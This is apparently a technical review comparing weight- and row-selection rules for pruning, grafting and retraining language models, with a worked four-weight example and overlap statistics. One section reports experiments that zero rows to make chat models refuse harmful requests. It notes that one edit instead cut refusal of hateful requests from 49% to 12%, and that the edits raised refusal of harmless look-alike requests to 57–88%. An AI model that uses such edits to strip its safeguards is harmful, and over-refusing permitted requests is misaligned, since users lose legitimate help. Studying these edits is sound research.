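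A ranking can be easy to reproduce and still be wrong. Mean activation ranked the rows almost the same way with 8 samples as with 128, yet removing the rows it ranked as dispensable raised Llama 3's perplexity to 140,000, which is worse than guessing uniformly from its vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. The ranking was stable because a row's average output size changes little from one text to another, but that average doesn't measure whether the model needs the row. Relevance propagation gave the least stable ranking, but removing the rows it ranked lowest did far less harm.

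The two attribution rules and their consensus also did much less harm than the other four rules in every other model at this budget.

| Model | Unedited | Best of the other four rules | Relevance propagation | Integrated gradients | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.5 | 93,800 | 288 | 603 | 149 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 13.3 | 48,300 | 599 | 993 | 120 |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.6 | 65,900 | 724 | 229 | 187 |
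| Gemma-3-12B | 19.0 | 317,000 | 514 | 135 | 141 |

These differences are less useful than the figures suggest. On eight other tests, the unedited Llama-3.1-8B averaged 67.1% accuracy. Removing the lowest-ranked 30% of its rows reduced this to 39.2% with the consensus rule, 38.3% with integrated gradients and 29.2% with relevance propagation. Random selection gave 31.6%, so by this measure relevance propagation was no better than chance at finding rows that could be removed with less damage.

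Eswar and colleagues also summarise each rule by the difference between its two perplexities. This works poorly because the larger perplexity dominates the difference. Mean activation has a positive difference of 791,000 even though both copies of the model are useless. The difference is negative for Wanda in two models, but it is also negative for random selection in four, so differences between two broken models probably mean very little.

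A layer-matched control further weakens the case for relevance propagation. In Llama-3.1-8B, zeroing the control's random rows gave a perplexity of 459, compared with 830 for the real mask. In Qwen3-8B, the figures were 649 and 724. Relevance propagation's advantage over plain random selection therefore came from choosing the right layers. Integrated gradients, by contrast, chose well within layers, with perplexities of 98 in Llama and 229 in Qwen, compared with 1,301 and 3,239 for its controls.

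How the rules compare can also depend on the fraction of rows removed. Removing only the lowest-ranked 10% of Gemma's rows left its perplexity at 19.0 under Wanda and mean activation, but raised it to 36–57 under the attribution rules and their consensus. One possible reason is that Gemma 3 also has an image encoder, which is idle when the model reads text. If the audit included the encoder's rows, a rule based on activity would remove them first, with no effect on text perplexity.

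Eswar and colleagues suggest that rows on which the two attribution rules disagree carry a stronger signal than rows on which they agree. In Llama, zeroing the rows that only relevance propagation ranked in the lowest 30% gave a perplexity of 28, compared with 66 for the 30% consensus mask. But the first mask removed fewer rows, probably about 10%. A consensus mask of 10% gave a perplexity of 16, so the smaller size could explain the result.

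### Making a model refuse

The second part of the audit tested whether the rules could find rows related to a particular behaviour. For four chat models, Eswar and colleagues built masks as follows:

1. Take 64 harmful requests, each with a similar harmless one. For every request, subtract the model's scores for words that open a compliant answer from its scores for words that open a refusal.
2. Use relevance propagation or integrated gradients to find the rows that push this difference towards compliance.
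3. Favour rows that do so more for harmful requests than for harmless ones, and penalise rows that matter for ordinary text.
4. Zero the top-ranked rows.

The deleted rows promote compliance, so the refusals must come from what remains in the model. A successful mask shows that deleting those rows is enough to produce refusals, not that the rows contain the ability to refuse. Eswar and colleagues say they did not test whether any of the rows are necessary.

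In Llama-3.1-8B, the attribution rules and their consensus raised refusal of requests involving hate or crime to 82–95%, with refusal of the matched harmless requests at 8% or less. Mean activation had the opposite effect, reducing refusal of hateful requests from 49% to 12%. The earlier result for hateful requests comes from one of five layer-matched comparisons that Eswar and colleagues ran for relevance propagation, each with three random masks:

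| Topic | Rows zeroed | Refusal rate, selected rows | Refusal rate, layer-matched rows | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 2% | 0.814 | 0.274 | 0.540 |
| Crime | 2% | 0.926 | 0.264 | 0.662 |
| Adult | 1% | 0.498 | 0.043 | 0.455 |
| Medical | 10% | 0.768 | 0.003 | 0.765 |
| Legal | 10% | 0.560 | 0.005 | 0.555 |

Here, unlike in the test on ordinary text, relevance propagation clearly selected better rows than random selection within each layer. The size of the gap is less certain, because the selected masks used the best of 36 settings for each topic and the controls had no such search. The largest gap, for medical requests, is also hard to interpret. Deleting 10% of the rows reduced the selected model's mathematics score to about zero, and random deletions of that size may have left the control models unable to write a refusal.

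The milder edits had side effects too. Refusal of harmless requests written to look harmful rose from about 30% to 57–88%. Edits for hate and crime also reduced accuracy on school mathematics by 22–34 points from a starting score of 51%.

Neither attribution rule was better everywhere. Integrated gradients produced more refusals in nine of ten comparisons on the two smaller Llama models, while each rule produced more in five of the ten comparisons on the larger Llama and Qwen models. The two rules' top 1% of rows had a Jaccard overlap of 3–6%, compared with about 0.5% for a random mask. For sets of equal size, this means that only 6–11% of the rows in one were also in the other. The edits zeroed between 0.5% and 15% of the rows, so these overlaps describe the top of each ranking, not the exact sets whose deletion made the models refuse.

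## A four-weight example in which the rules disagree

Two rules can select different weights because one of them approximates badly, as some of the damage estimates did. They can also disagree when every score is exact, because they measure different things. The four-weight model below, which is constructed rather than trained, is small enough to check this by hand.

### The second-order estimate

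Adding a curvature term improves the gradient estimate of the damage from reverting weight i. The loss rises by approximately

−gᵢΔᵢ + ½HᵢᵢΔᵢ²

where Hᵢᵢ is the curvature, the rate at which the gradient gᵢ changes as weight i changes. At a minimum of the loss every gradient is zero, so only the second term remains:

½HᵢᵢΔᵢ²

The estimate comes from *Optimal Brain Damage* by Le Cun, Denker and Solla, who used it to choose which weights of a small digit-recognition network to set to zero. *Harnessing Optimization Dynamics for Curvature-Informed Model Merging* (Mahdavinia, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2025) applies the reverting version to fine-tuned language models.

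The damage depends on both curvature and movement. A movement rule uses only the movement Δᵢ, and a Fisher rule uses only an approximation to the curvature, so a weight can come first in one ranking and last in the other. Fine-tuning often stops short of a minimum, in which case the gradient term also matters, but in this example training continues until the loss is zero, so that term can be ignored.

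### The model and its scores

Call the weights A, B, C and D, and write dA, dB, dC and dD for how far each has moved from its pretrained value. The model has two outputs, both 0 before fine-tuning:

output one = dA + dB + dC + 0.1 dD

output two = 3 dA

The task is to raise output one from 0 to 1 while keeping output two at 0. The loss is half the sum of the squared errors, so it starts at 0.5. Weights B and C are interchangeable, D has a tenth of their effect, and A can't raise output one without also changing output two.

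Under gradient descent, the gradients for B, C and D are in the ratio 10:10:1 at every step, so these weights move in that ratio. A starts off as fast as B, but as soon as output two leaves 0, the error in that output pushes A back. With very small steps, A rises to about 0.07 and then returns to 0. Training ends with dB = dC = 0.498 and dD = 0.050. This agrees with *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024), which proves that for linear problems with more weights than equations, gradient descent from zero with a small enough learning rate reaches the exact solution with the smallest total squared movement.

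The pretrained values are 2 for A, 0.5 for B and C, and 1 for D. They affect only the zeroing scores.

| Score | A | B (C is identical) | D | Selected with a budget of one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net movement | 0 | 0.498 | 0.050 | B or C |
| Size of starting gradient | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | A, B or C |
| Diagonal Fisher | 10 | 1 | 0.01 | A |
| Loss after grafting it alone | 0.5 | 0.126 | 0.495 | B or C |
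| Damage from reverting it | 0 | 0.124 | 0.00001 | B or C |
| Damage from zeroing it | 20 | 0.498 | 0.0055 | A |
| Loss after retraining it alone | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | B, C or D |

To compute the Fisher row, we assume that each output is the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1. A weight's Fisher information is then the sum of its squared effects on the two outputs, which for A is 1² + 3² = 10. With this loss, the curvature equals the Fisher information, so the second-order estimate is exact.

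### A high score without an update

Fisher and zeroing both select A, although its net update is zero. Reverting A therefore leaves the fine-tuned model unchanged, and grafting it leaves the pretrained model unchanged. Retraining A alone lowers the loss only from 0.5 to 0.45, because at dA = 0.1 any further change increases the loss on output two by as much as it reduces the loss on output one. With a one-weight mask, the model can learn the task by retraining any weight except A.

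A's Fisher score is high because the model is very sensitive to A, but most of that sensitivity is in output two, which should not change in this task. The starting gradient does not show this problem either, because output two is still correct at the start, so A looks exactly as useful as B.

Zeroing selects A for a different reason. It removes A's pretrained value of 2, which shifts output one by −2 and output two by −6. The damage is 20, forty times the loss before fine-tuning, and none of it comes from removing what the model learned in fine-tuning. Even for B, which fine-tuning did change, zeroing does four times as much damage as reverting, because it also removes the half of B's value that was there before fine-tuning.

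The empirical Fisher produces a third ranking. On the pretrained model, with the task's labels, it is 1 for A, B and C and 0.01 for D, so A no longer differs from B and C. After fine-tuning, it is zero for every weight, because the model fits its labels perfectly and every gradient is zero. The diagonal Fisher is the same before and after fine-tuning, since it does not use the labels.

Real models may contain many weights like A. Zhu and colleagues compared the weights that reinforcement learning changed with "principal" weights, which are the largest in a simplified, low-rank version of their matrix. They used principal weights as a stand-in for high-curvature ones because measuring curvature would take too much computation. Reinforcement learning changed principal weights less often than expected by chance, whereas Zhu and colleagues describe supervised fine-tuning as targeting them. Rounding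 may explain part of this result, because it hides more of the updates to large weights, and principal weights tend to be large. When they excluded principal weights that were small in the original matrix, the overlap between principal and changed weights fell further, which would also be expected from rounding.

### Two weights with the same job

B and C have the same score under every rule, so a rule that selects only one weight has to break the tie arbitrarily. Learning the mask doesn't help, because if both scores start equal, they receive equal gradients at every step and stay equal, so only random noise or the order of the weights can separate B and C. Two researchers could therefore report masks that perform identically but have no weight in common.

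Single scores also give the wrong cost for removing both. Reverting B or C alone costs 0.124, so adding the scores predicts 0.248. The true cost of reverting both is 0.495, twice that. The missing part comes from the cross terms, one for each pair of weights in the set:

HᵢⱼΔᵢΔⱼ

where Hᵢⱼ is the rate at which weight i's gradient changes as weight j changes. For B and C, this rate is 1 and the term is 0.498 × 0.498, or about 0.248. *FedFit* (2026), a method for training sparse networks, divides the predicted damage within each layer in the same way, into a sum of single-weight scores and an interaction term.

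With cross terms, reverting two weights together can also raise the loss by less than the sum of their separate increases. Suppose fine-tuning had instead solved the task with dB = 1.5 and dC = −0.5, leaving A and D unchanged. Reverting B would raise the loss by 1.125 and reverting C by 0.125, but reverting both would raise it by only 0.5, because the two updates partly cancel. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) warns of both kinds of error when researchers rank weights for removal, and adds that selecting only a few weights does not guarantee small interactions. In the original example, the interaction between two weights doubles the increase in loss.

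When this matters in practice depends on the network and on how many weights are removed. In Le Cun and colleagues' network of about 2,600 weights, the sum of single scores predicted the damage well until they had deleted about 800 weights, or 30%, after which the true damage was larger than predicted. They attribute the gap to cross terms and to the larger weights they were by then deleting, for which a second-order estimate is too crude.

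In *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, Hassibi and Stork found large cross terms in every problem they examined. Their clearest example is a nine-weight network that computes whether exactly one of its two inputs is on. They compared three rules for choosing one weight to delete, and each rule selected a different weight. Deleting the smallest weight, or the one with the lowest single-weight damage estimate, left a network that could not solve the task even after more training. Their own rule, which uses the cross terms and adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for the deletion, left a network with no errors. From other starting points, the two simpler rules sometimes selected the correct weight, while Hassibi and Stork's rule always did.

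The damage from reverting a weight depends on whether the other weights can adjust afterward. In the four-weight model, reverting B causes damage of 0.124 if the other weights stay fixed, but none if C can then move from 0.498 to 0.995. The same is true of C, and D's small contribution is even easier to replace. When the other weights can adjust, none of the four updates is necessary by itself, although the task needs at least one of B, C and D to move. Zeroing A would still cause damage of 18, because no other weight affects output two.

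### A weight that can learn but hardly moved

D comes last or nearly last in every row of the table except the final one. Grafting it recovers 1% of the improvement, and reverting it does almost no damage. Yet training D alone is enough to learn the whole task, with D moving 10 units instead of 0.05. It moved so little in the full run because B and C reduced the error first. Panigrahi and colleagues found a similar pattern with biases, which trained well alone but made poor grafts.

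Whether a masked retraining test would discover this depends on the learning rate. When gradient descent trains a single weight, each step multiplies the remaining error by

1 − learning rate × curvature

A learning rate of 0.1 is stable for the full model. At that rate, training B alone removes 10% of the error per step and leaves less than 1% of it after 44 steps. D's curvature is 0.01, a hundredth of B's, so each step removes only 0.1% of the error. After 44 steps D's loss is still 0.458, higher than the 0.45 that A reaches in its first step. A researcher who stopped there would rank A above D, even though only D reaches zero loss with more training.

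Raising D's learning rate to 10, a hundred times the original, makes its error shrink exactly as fast as B's. This rate would make the full model diverge, but it is safe when training D alone because the highest stable learning rate for a single weight is 2 divided by its curvature, or 200 for D. *Random Masking Finds Winning Tickets for Parameter Efficient Fine-tuning* (Xu and Zhang, 2024) uses the same relation to explain why very sparse random masks need unusually large learning rates.

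D might not work as well in a real network. The example is linear, so each unit of change in D has the same effect however far D has already moved. In a real model, moving one weight 200 times as far as it went in the full run would usually take the model well outside the range where its original gradient and curvature are a good guide.

### The same task with an Adam-like optimiser

With gradient descent, the four weights rank in the same order by how far they moved as by how much damage reverting them does. B and C tie for first, followed by D and then A, so a researcher would select the same weights under either rule. Movement understates the differences in damage, since B moved ten times as far as D but reverting B does 10,000 times as much damage.

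This agreement depends on the optimiser. Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026), in *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, use sign descent as a simple stand-in for Adam. Sign descent moves every weight by the same amount at each step and uses the gradient only to choose the direction. If the steps shrink towards zero during training, A again rises and returns to 0, while B, C and D move together and all end at 0.476.

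| Weight | Movement, gradient descent | Damage from reverting | Movement, sign descent | Damage from reverting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B (C is identical) | 0.498 | 0.124 | 0.476 | 0.113 |
| D | 0.050 | 0.00001 | 0.476 | 0.001 |

Movement now gives D and B the same rank, although reverting B does 100 times as much damage as reverting D. Adam can reach this endpoint. *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning*, a 2017 paper, proves that Adam and RMSProp converge to equal-sized weights on a class of linear problems that includes this one if A stays frozen.

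Sign descent also changes how much D's learning rate has to rise when D trains alone, because the steps do not shrink with the gradient. D therefore needs only ten times B's rate to cover ten times the distance.

### Multiplying movement by curvature

The obvious remedy is to rank weights by FᵢΔᵢ², the product of Fisher score and squared movement. In the example, this gives the same order as ranking them by how much reverting each one actually increases the loss, with either optimiser. It also solves the rescaling problem, because rescaling has opposite effects on the two factors, which cancel in the product.

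Mahdavinia and colleagues rank updates this way, but use Adam's stored average of squared gradients in place of the Fisher. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B separately for mathematics, code and following precise instructions, then compared grafts of the top-ranked updates with grafts of the largest ones. At budgets of 1–5%, grafts chosen by the product scored 0.10 to 0.16 higher than those chosen by movement on an instruction-following test with a maximum score of 1. At 40%, both kinds of graft preserved the fine-tuned performance, but they kept updates from different parts of the model. Ranking by movement kept about 30% of the updates to the first layer's query weights, which help determine which tokens an attention layer draws information from, while ranking by the product kept 1%. For the value weights of one early layer, movement kept 42% and the product kept 82%. Like D under sign descent,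 the query updates are large but have little estimated effect on the loss.

The product also works better for zeroing, at least in small image classifiers. In *Optimal Pruning for Neural Architectures using Fisher Information Distances*, Berman, Fu and colleagues (2026) removed weights in stages, without retraining, until none were left. Averaged across all the stages, a small transformer trained on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, kept 48% of its original accuracy when they ranked weights by Fisher information, 68% by size, and 75% by the product. Recomputing the Fisher scores at each stage raised the last figure to 79%. Fisher alone did worse than size in three of their four settings and about equally well in the fourth. In the easiest setting, the product did slightly worse than size until they recomputed the scores.

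"Fisher pruning" refers to two different rules. Berman and colleagues use the name for ranking by Fisher information alone, the rule that did badly in these results. Li and colleagues use it for ranking by θᵢ²Fᵢ/2, which puts weights in the same order as Berman and colleagues' basic product.

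## How much the selected sets overlap

In the four-weight model, each rule selected only one weight, so any two rules chose either the same weight or different ones. Real masks contain thousands or millions of weights, so two masks can partly overlap. The measured overlap depends on the metric, how many weights are selected, and how each rule distributes them across layers.

### Two measures and their chance levels

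For two masks of equal size, the shared fraction s divides the number of weights in both by the number in one of them, while the Jaccard overlap J divides it by the number in either. If each mask selects 100 weights and 50 of them are in both, s is 50/100, or 50%, while J is 50/150, or 0.33. Each converts into the other:

s = 2J / (1 + J)

J = s / (2 − s)

For small overlaps, J is about half of s, so confusing the two can change a result by nearly a factor of two. Eswar and colleagues confuse them when they describe their Jaccard overlap of 3–6% as 3–6 shared rows out of every 100. The correct count is 6–11.

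Overlap is harder to interpret when the masks differ in size. If a 1% mask lies entirely inside a 10% mask, the shared weights make up 100% of the smaller mask but 10% of the larger, and J is 0.1, the highest value possible for masks of these sizes.

For two random masks with budget p, the chance level for the shared fraction is simply p. The conversion then gives

J = p / (2 − p)

which is 0.00005 at a budget of 0.01%, 0.005 at 1% and 0.18 at 30%. Tscheschner, Veas and Masana (2026), in *One Loop, Two Gains*, use an equivalent formula to compare masks for pruning image classifiers.

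Balashov measures overlap as a share of one run's changed weights, but computes the chance level as a share of all the weights in the model, by multiplying the shares that the two runs changed. If two unrelated runs each change 20% of the weights, this gives a chance level of 4% when the correct level is 20%, so the runs would appear to overlap five times as much as expected by chance.

Researchers often divide an overlap by its chance level, but the largest possible result is 1/p, which depends on the budget. In the distillation experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the weights with the most Fisher information and those with the largest gradients had a shared fraction of 37.1% at a budget of 0.5% and 37.8% at 5%. The agreement is almost the same, yet the first figure is 74 times chance and the second only 8 times. A better way to compare budgets is to ask how far the overlap has moved from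 chance towards a perfect match:

excess overlap = (s − p) / (1 − p)

This is 0 for unrelated masks and 1 for identical ones. For masks of equal size, it equals Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between two raters. On this scale, the two distillation figures become 37% and 35%.

### How shared layers raise the overlap

The chance level p is calculated as if a rule were equally likely to select any weight in the model. If two 1% masks both lie entirely in the same tenth of the model, each selects 10% of the weights there. Random choices within that tenth would then have a shared fraction of 10%, ten times the chance level, only because both rules selected from the same layers.

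To allow for this, let aₗ and bₗ be the numbers of weights that the two masks select in layer l, nₗ the number of weights in that layer, and k the size of each mask. The layer-matched chance level is

s = (1/k) × Σₗ aₗbₗ / nₗ

Weaker concentration has a smaller effect. In a model with ten equal layers, if both masks put half of their weights in the first layer and spread the rest evenly over the other nine, the chance level rises from 1% to 2.8%. The chance level can also fall below p. It is zero when the two masks have no layer in common, even if the rules would agree closely when choosing within the same layer. The formula works equally well for types of weight, such as value matrices or normalisation layers, and needs only the two masks, with no extra training.

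Overlap also depends on the unit of selection. Two masks can select weights from exactly the same rows without having any weights in common. Overlap between row masks is therefore not directly comparable with overlap between weight masks.

### Fisher masks and learned masks

The only direct comparison between two of the four families dates from 2023 and used RoBERTa-base, so it is mainly of historical interest. Panigrahi and colleagues compared their learned masks for four tasks with Sung and colleagues' Fisher masks of the same size. They also tested each mask as a graft.

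| Task | Budget | Jaccard overlap | Shared fraction | Learned graft | Fisher graft | Random graft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.01% | 9.2% | 17% | 92.4 | 90.8 | 77.8 |
| SST-2 | 1% | 1.9% | 4% | 92.3 | 91.6 | 78.7 |
| AG News | 0.01% | 7.6% | 14% | 91.1 | 80.3 | 65.8 |
| AG News | 1% | 1.1% | 2% | 91.0 | 71.8 | 67.8 |
| QNLI | 0.01% | 8.1% | 15% | 84.7 | 65.1 | 50.7 |
| QNLI | 1% | 1.9% | 4% | 86.5 | 78.9 | 50.7 |
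| QQP | 0.01% | 11.4% | 20% | 76.3 | 57.0 | 51.6 |
| QQP | 1% | 2.3% | 4% | 78.7 | 75.9 | 51.8 |

On SST-2, the overlap between the Fisher and learned masks is roughly 1,800 times chance at the smaller budget and 4 times chance at the larger one. At the smaller budget, the two masks of 8,500 weights share about 1,400, while random masks of that size would share less than one on average. At 1%, they share about 32,000 weights, compared with about 8,500 for random masks. So the two rules select some of the same top-ranked weights but overlap little beyond them.

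The masks may overlap partly because they select from the same layers or types of weight. Random selection would produce the SST-2 overlap at a budget of 0.01% only if both masks were drawn from the same pool of about 50,000 weights. A single attention matrix in RoBERTa-base has about 590,000, so drawing both masks from the same matrices would not be enough. But the normalisation layers have only about 38,000 weights in total, and the learned masks selected a disproportionate number of them. If half of each mask lay there, chance alone would give a shared fraction of about 6%, a third of the observed 17%. At a budget of 1%, far less concentration would explain the overlap, since two masks drawn at random from the same quarter of the model would overlap about as much as these did.

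The search's starting point is also a confound. The learned mask started from the weights that moved most. Under the plain gradient descent used here, those weights tend to have had large gradients and therefore high Fisher information, so movement may explain some of the agreement between the two masks. The starting set can't account for all of the overlap at the 0.01% budget, because it held only about 850 weights and the overlap contains 1,400. But the search also favoured weights that had moved. Larger learned masks used larger starting sets, so the 1% mask may consist mostly of weights selected for how much they moved.

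The graft scores have a different confound. Sung and colleagues designed Fisher masks for masked retraining, and a sensitive weight that hardly moved during full fine-tuning adds almost nothing to a graft. At 0.01% on QNLI, the Fisher graft scored 65.1, compared with 84.7 for the learned graft and 50.7 for the random graft. This is a poor result for Fisher as a way to choose grafts, but retraining the same weights might have worked well on QNLI.

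The overlap also predicted performance poorly. SST-2 and QNLI had similar overlaps at the 0.01% budget, but the Fisher graft recovered about 90% of the fine-tuning improvement on SST-2 and 39% on QNLI. On three of the four tasks, the Fisher graft came closer to the learned graft's score as the budget rose from 0.01% to 1%, even though the overlap fell.

AG News was the exception, as its Fisher graft's score fell from 80.3 to 71.8 even though the larger mask presumably contained the smaller one. Adding more of the fine-tuned values may have made the model worse, which can happen when some updates help only in combination with others. But the standard deviation at the larger budget was 13.2 points, so the drop could also be noise.

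### Three rules for low-rank adapters

A more recent comparison covers rules for deciding which parts of a LoRA adapter to train. An adapter adds the product of two small matrices, B and A, to a frozen weight matrix W. Each row of B affects one row of W, and each column of A affects one column. Damirchi, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025), in *The Quest for Winning Tickets in Low-Rank Adapters*, scored the rows and columns of W in the pretrained model, then trained only the matching parts of the adapter. They used three scores:

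- The SVD score measures how closely a row or column aligns with the dominant directions of W. It uses only the pretrained weights.
- SNIP adds up the absolute gradients in a row or column.
- IMP also takes the size of each weight into account by multiplying it by the gradient, much like the quick estimate of the damage from zeroing.

Under each of these rules, the size of the mask varied by layer and by dataset. For each layer, the procedure removed the lowest-scoring parts of W until accuracy on a few labelled images fell below 90% of its starting value. The number of rows and columns left determined the mask's size.

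With CLIP on CIFAR-10, the SVD masks overlapped with the gradient-based ones by more than 50% in each of the first six layers, and by less in later layers. The pattern differed on other datasets. Damirchi and colleagues first say that Pets, a dataset of cat and dog breed photographs, also had more than 50% overlap in the early layers, but then contradict this by calling its overlap consistently low in all layers.

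An overlap of 50% may be close to chance here. The CIFAR-10 masks kept about 25% of the adapter's weights, with more in the early layers than in the late ones. If the first six of the twelve layers kept 45% and the last six kept 5%, unrelated masks would overlap by 45% in the early layers and 5% in the late ones, which is roughly the reported pattern. The Pets masks kept about 21% and were of similar size in every layer, so chance would give a low overlap throughout, which also matches the reported result. Damirchi and colleagues attribute the lower overlap in later layers to the smaller masks there, but the same reasoning applies to the high overlap in early layers, where the masks are larger. Without a chance level for each layer, these figures are weak evidence that the rules agree.

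Agreement on rows and columns also overstates agreement on individual weights. A weight in W can change only if the mask keeps both its row and its column. If two masks share half of their rows and half of their columns, they share only a quarter of the weights that can change.

The same study compared masks from different samples of labelled images. The SVD masks overlapped heavily, and on GTSRB, a set of traffic-sign photographs, they were identical in every layer. This is expected because the images affect only where the SVD ranking stops, not the ranking itself. The gradient-based masks also overlapped substantially between samples.

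Whatever the true level of agreement, it made little difference to accuracy. Averaged over seven image datasets, the full adapter scored 81.4%, the SVD mask 81.5%, and random masks with the same number of rows and columns in each layer 81.8%. Damirchi and colleagues also trained the inverse of the SVD mask, which shares no weights with it. The inverse scored 81.1%, within half a point of the SVD mask, although it had more weights to train.

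### The overlaps on one scale

The table puts the figures with a known budget on a common scale. The upper rows compare different rules, and the last five compare a rule with itself. For sets of equal size, the budget is also the shared fraction expected by chance. The Jaccard index expected by chance is in brackets.

| Comparison | What differed | Unit | Budget | Jaccard overlap (chance) | Shared fraction | Excess overlap |
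|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher and learned masks, Panigrahi and colleagues | Rule | Weight | 0.01% | 0.08–0.11 (0.00005) | 14–20% | 14–20% |
| The same, larger masks | Rule | Weight | 0.1% | 0.02–0.07 (0.0005) | 4–12% | 3–12% |
| The same, largest masks | Rule | Weight | 1% | 0.01–0.02 (0.005) | 2–4% | 1–4% |
| Fisher and gradient, reinforcement learning, Zhang and colleagues | Rule | Weight | 1% | 0.31 (0.005) | 47% | 47% |
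| Fisher and gradient, start of distillation, Zhang and colleagues | Rule | Weight | 1% | 0.22 (0.005) | 36% | 35% |
| Relevance propagation and integrated gradients, refusal, Eswar and colleagues | Rule | Row | 1% | 0.03–0.06 (0.005) | 6–11% | 5–10% |
| The same two rules and their consensus, ordinary text, Eswar and colleagues | Rule | Row | 30% | 0.63–0.68 (0.18) | 77–81% | 68–73% |
| Magnitude, Wanda and mean activation, Eswar and colleagues | Rule | Row | 30% | 0.37–0.72 (0.18) | 54–84% | 34–77% |
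| Fisher, Zhang and colleagues | 250 training steps and a new sample | Weight | 1% | 0.62 (0.005) | 77% | 76% |
| Relevance propagation, Eswar and colleagues | 8 or 128 text samples | Row | 30% | 0.64 (0.18) | 78% | 68% |
| Integrated gradients, Eswar and colleagues | 8 or 128 text samples | Row | 30% | 0.76 (0.18) | 86% | 80% |
| Movement, Mukherjee and colleagues | Random seed | Weight | 37% | 0.43 (0.22) | 61% | 38% |
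| Pruning by weight size, Tscheschner and colleagues | Training images | Weight | 5% | About 0.25 (0.026) | About 40% | About 37% |

Among the small masks, those selected by Fisher and gradient scores overlap most, as expected, because the two scores belong to the same family and use the same underlying sensitivities. Fisher and learned masks overlap much less, and the gap widens as the budget grows. At a 1% budget, the excess overlap is at least 35% for Fisher and gradient masks but at most 4% for Fisher and learned masks. The models and training methods also differ, so the selection rules may not explain the whole gap.

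A rule's agreement with itself is a useful baseline for interpreting its agreement with other rules. If repeating the selection on new data changes a quarter of a mask, then sharing three-quarters of its weights with another rule's mask is about as much agreement as one could expect. At a 30% budget, the attribution rules agreed with one another about as well as relevance propagation agreed with itself when it had 8 text samples instead of 128. This is weak evidence of close agreement, because eight samples is very few and the average between rules includes the consensus ranking, which is built from the other two and so must resemble them.

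The same two attribution rules had an excess overlap of only 5–10% in the refusal experiments, partly because the budget was smaller. The refusal masks also used the difference between the importance rankings for harmful and harmless requests, which removes much of what the rules would agree on, such as rows that matter for nearly all text.

Simpler rules can produce similar masks for reasons that have little to do with importance. In Llama-3.1-8B, the masks from weight magnitude, Wanda and mean activation had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.72 in the attention layers and 0.44 in the multilayer perceptrons. In Qwen3-8B, the figures were 0.49 and 0.37. Eswar and colleagues suggest that in Llama's attention layers all three masks reflect an obvious difference in weight size. These rules did badly when used to rank rows for deletion, so high overlap between rules is not evidence that they are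 right.

Changing the selection rule can alter a mask more than changing the target behaviour. With relevance propagation on Qwen3-8B, the refusal masks for hate and crime had a Jaccard overlap of 0.445, and those for medical and legal requests 0.287. Between these two groups of topics, the overlap was at most 0.13. For the same topic, masks from relevance propagation and integrated gradients overlapped by only 0.03–0.06. If the masks were of similar size, the rule predicts which rows are in a mask better than the topic does. Li and Subramani's results for larger components showed the same pattern.

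Variation between fine-tuning runs also limits overlap for rules that depend on the update. Two reinforcement-learning runs with different seeds had an excess overlap of only 38% in the weights they changed. A movement mask from one run might therefore differ from another rule's mask from a different run, even if the two rules would agree on a single model.

The pruning masks also show how much a selection can depend on the training data. Tscheschner and colleagues repeatedly trained an image classifier from the same starting weights, adding newly labelled images each round, and compared six methods of choosing those images. After the first round, when all six methods had the same data, their masks were identical. By the end, the overlap had fallen to roughly ten times the level expected by chance. These masks select the largest weights in a trained network, not the largest updates, so they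 are only an indirect guide to movement masks.

### Pairs without a direct comparison

Of the six possible pairs among the four families, a brief literature search found a published figure for the overlap between weight masks for only one, Fisher and learned masks. It found none for movement against Fisher, or for damage against any of the other three, though such figures may exist. For movement and learned masks, Panigrahi and colleagues say that the most-moved weights agree with the final mask in many places, but they give no figure, and their mask search started from those weights, which makes some agreement likely. They also say, without a figure, that learned masks from different training sets for the same task overlap heavily. That figure would help to show whether a learned mask's 17% overlap with a Fisher mask is low because the rules differ or because the mask search is unstable.

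Li and colleagues found that Fisher masks and masks from Adam's stored values performed almost equally well, but this doesn't show how much the masks overlap, because two masks can perform alike without selecting the same weights. At the 50% budget Li and colleagues describe, even unrelated masks would share half of their weights.

Mahdavinia and colleagues' grafts limit the possible overlap between two related selection rules, ranking updates by movement alone and ranking them by movement and curvature together. In the first layer's query weights, the movement-only rule kept about 30 times as many updates, so at most about one in 30 of its updates could also be in the other mask. This limit applies only to that matrix, and the overlap elsewhere could be much higher.

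The overlap between movement and gradient masks depends on the optimiser. After one step of plain gradient descent, the two rankings are identical, but after one step of Adam, ranking by movement barely distinguishes the weights. Over a longer run, the overlap also depends on how much the gradients change. A single overlap figure would therefore be a poor guide to models trained in other ways.

Learned masks and damage rankings should agree when each update contributes independently. They should diverge when two updates can replace each other. Removing either one alone then does little damage, so both rank low, but a mask search still has to select one of them.

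One experiment could measure the overlap for all six pairs of rules. It would fine-tune the same model twice with different seeds, apply all four rules to each run at several budgets, and report every overlap with its layer-matched chance level. Comparing masks within a run would show how much the rules' selections differ for the same update, and comparing each rule's masks between runs would show how much of that difference exceeds the rule's own variation across seeds.

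## Which rule picks subnetworks that train best

Masked retraining directly tests which rule picks the subnetworks that train best, by comparing the final scores of masks of the same size. Researchers can't judge this from overlap, because two masks with few weights in common may train equally well. But the final scores also depend on the training settings, and the learning rate in particular can determine which mask scores highest.

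### Eight rules under the same settings

Liu and colleagues scored the weights of several pretrained language models with eight rules, then trained the top-scoring weights under each rule. Each budget matched the number of weights LoRA would train. In the table, g is a weight's gradient on the task and θ is its pretrained value. The first three columns give the average over six GLUE tasks. The fourth gives accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and the last gives accuracy on MMLU, averaged over two models, each trained on two sets of conversations.

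| Rule | What it scores | BERT, 0.27% | RoBERTa, 0.24% | OPT-350m, 0.35% | Gemma 2 2B, GSM8K | Two models, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | g | 87.4 | 90.3 | 88.5 | 43.7 | 61.9 |
| Fisher (empirical) | g² | 86.9 | 89.1 | 78.3 | 35.9 | 60.2 |
| SNIP | Size of g × θ | 85.0 | 89.0 | 87.6 | 34.7 | 61.2 |
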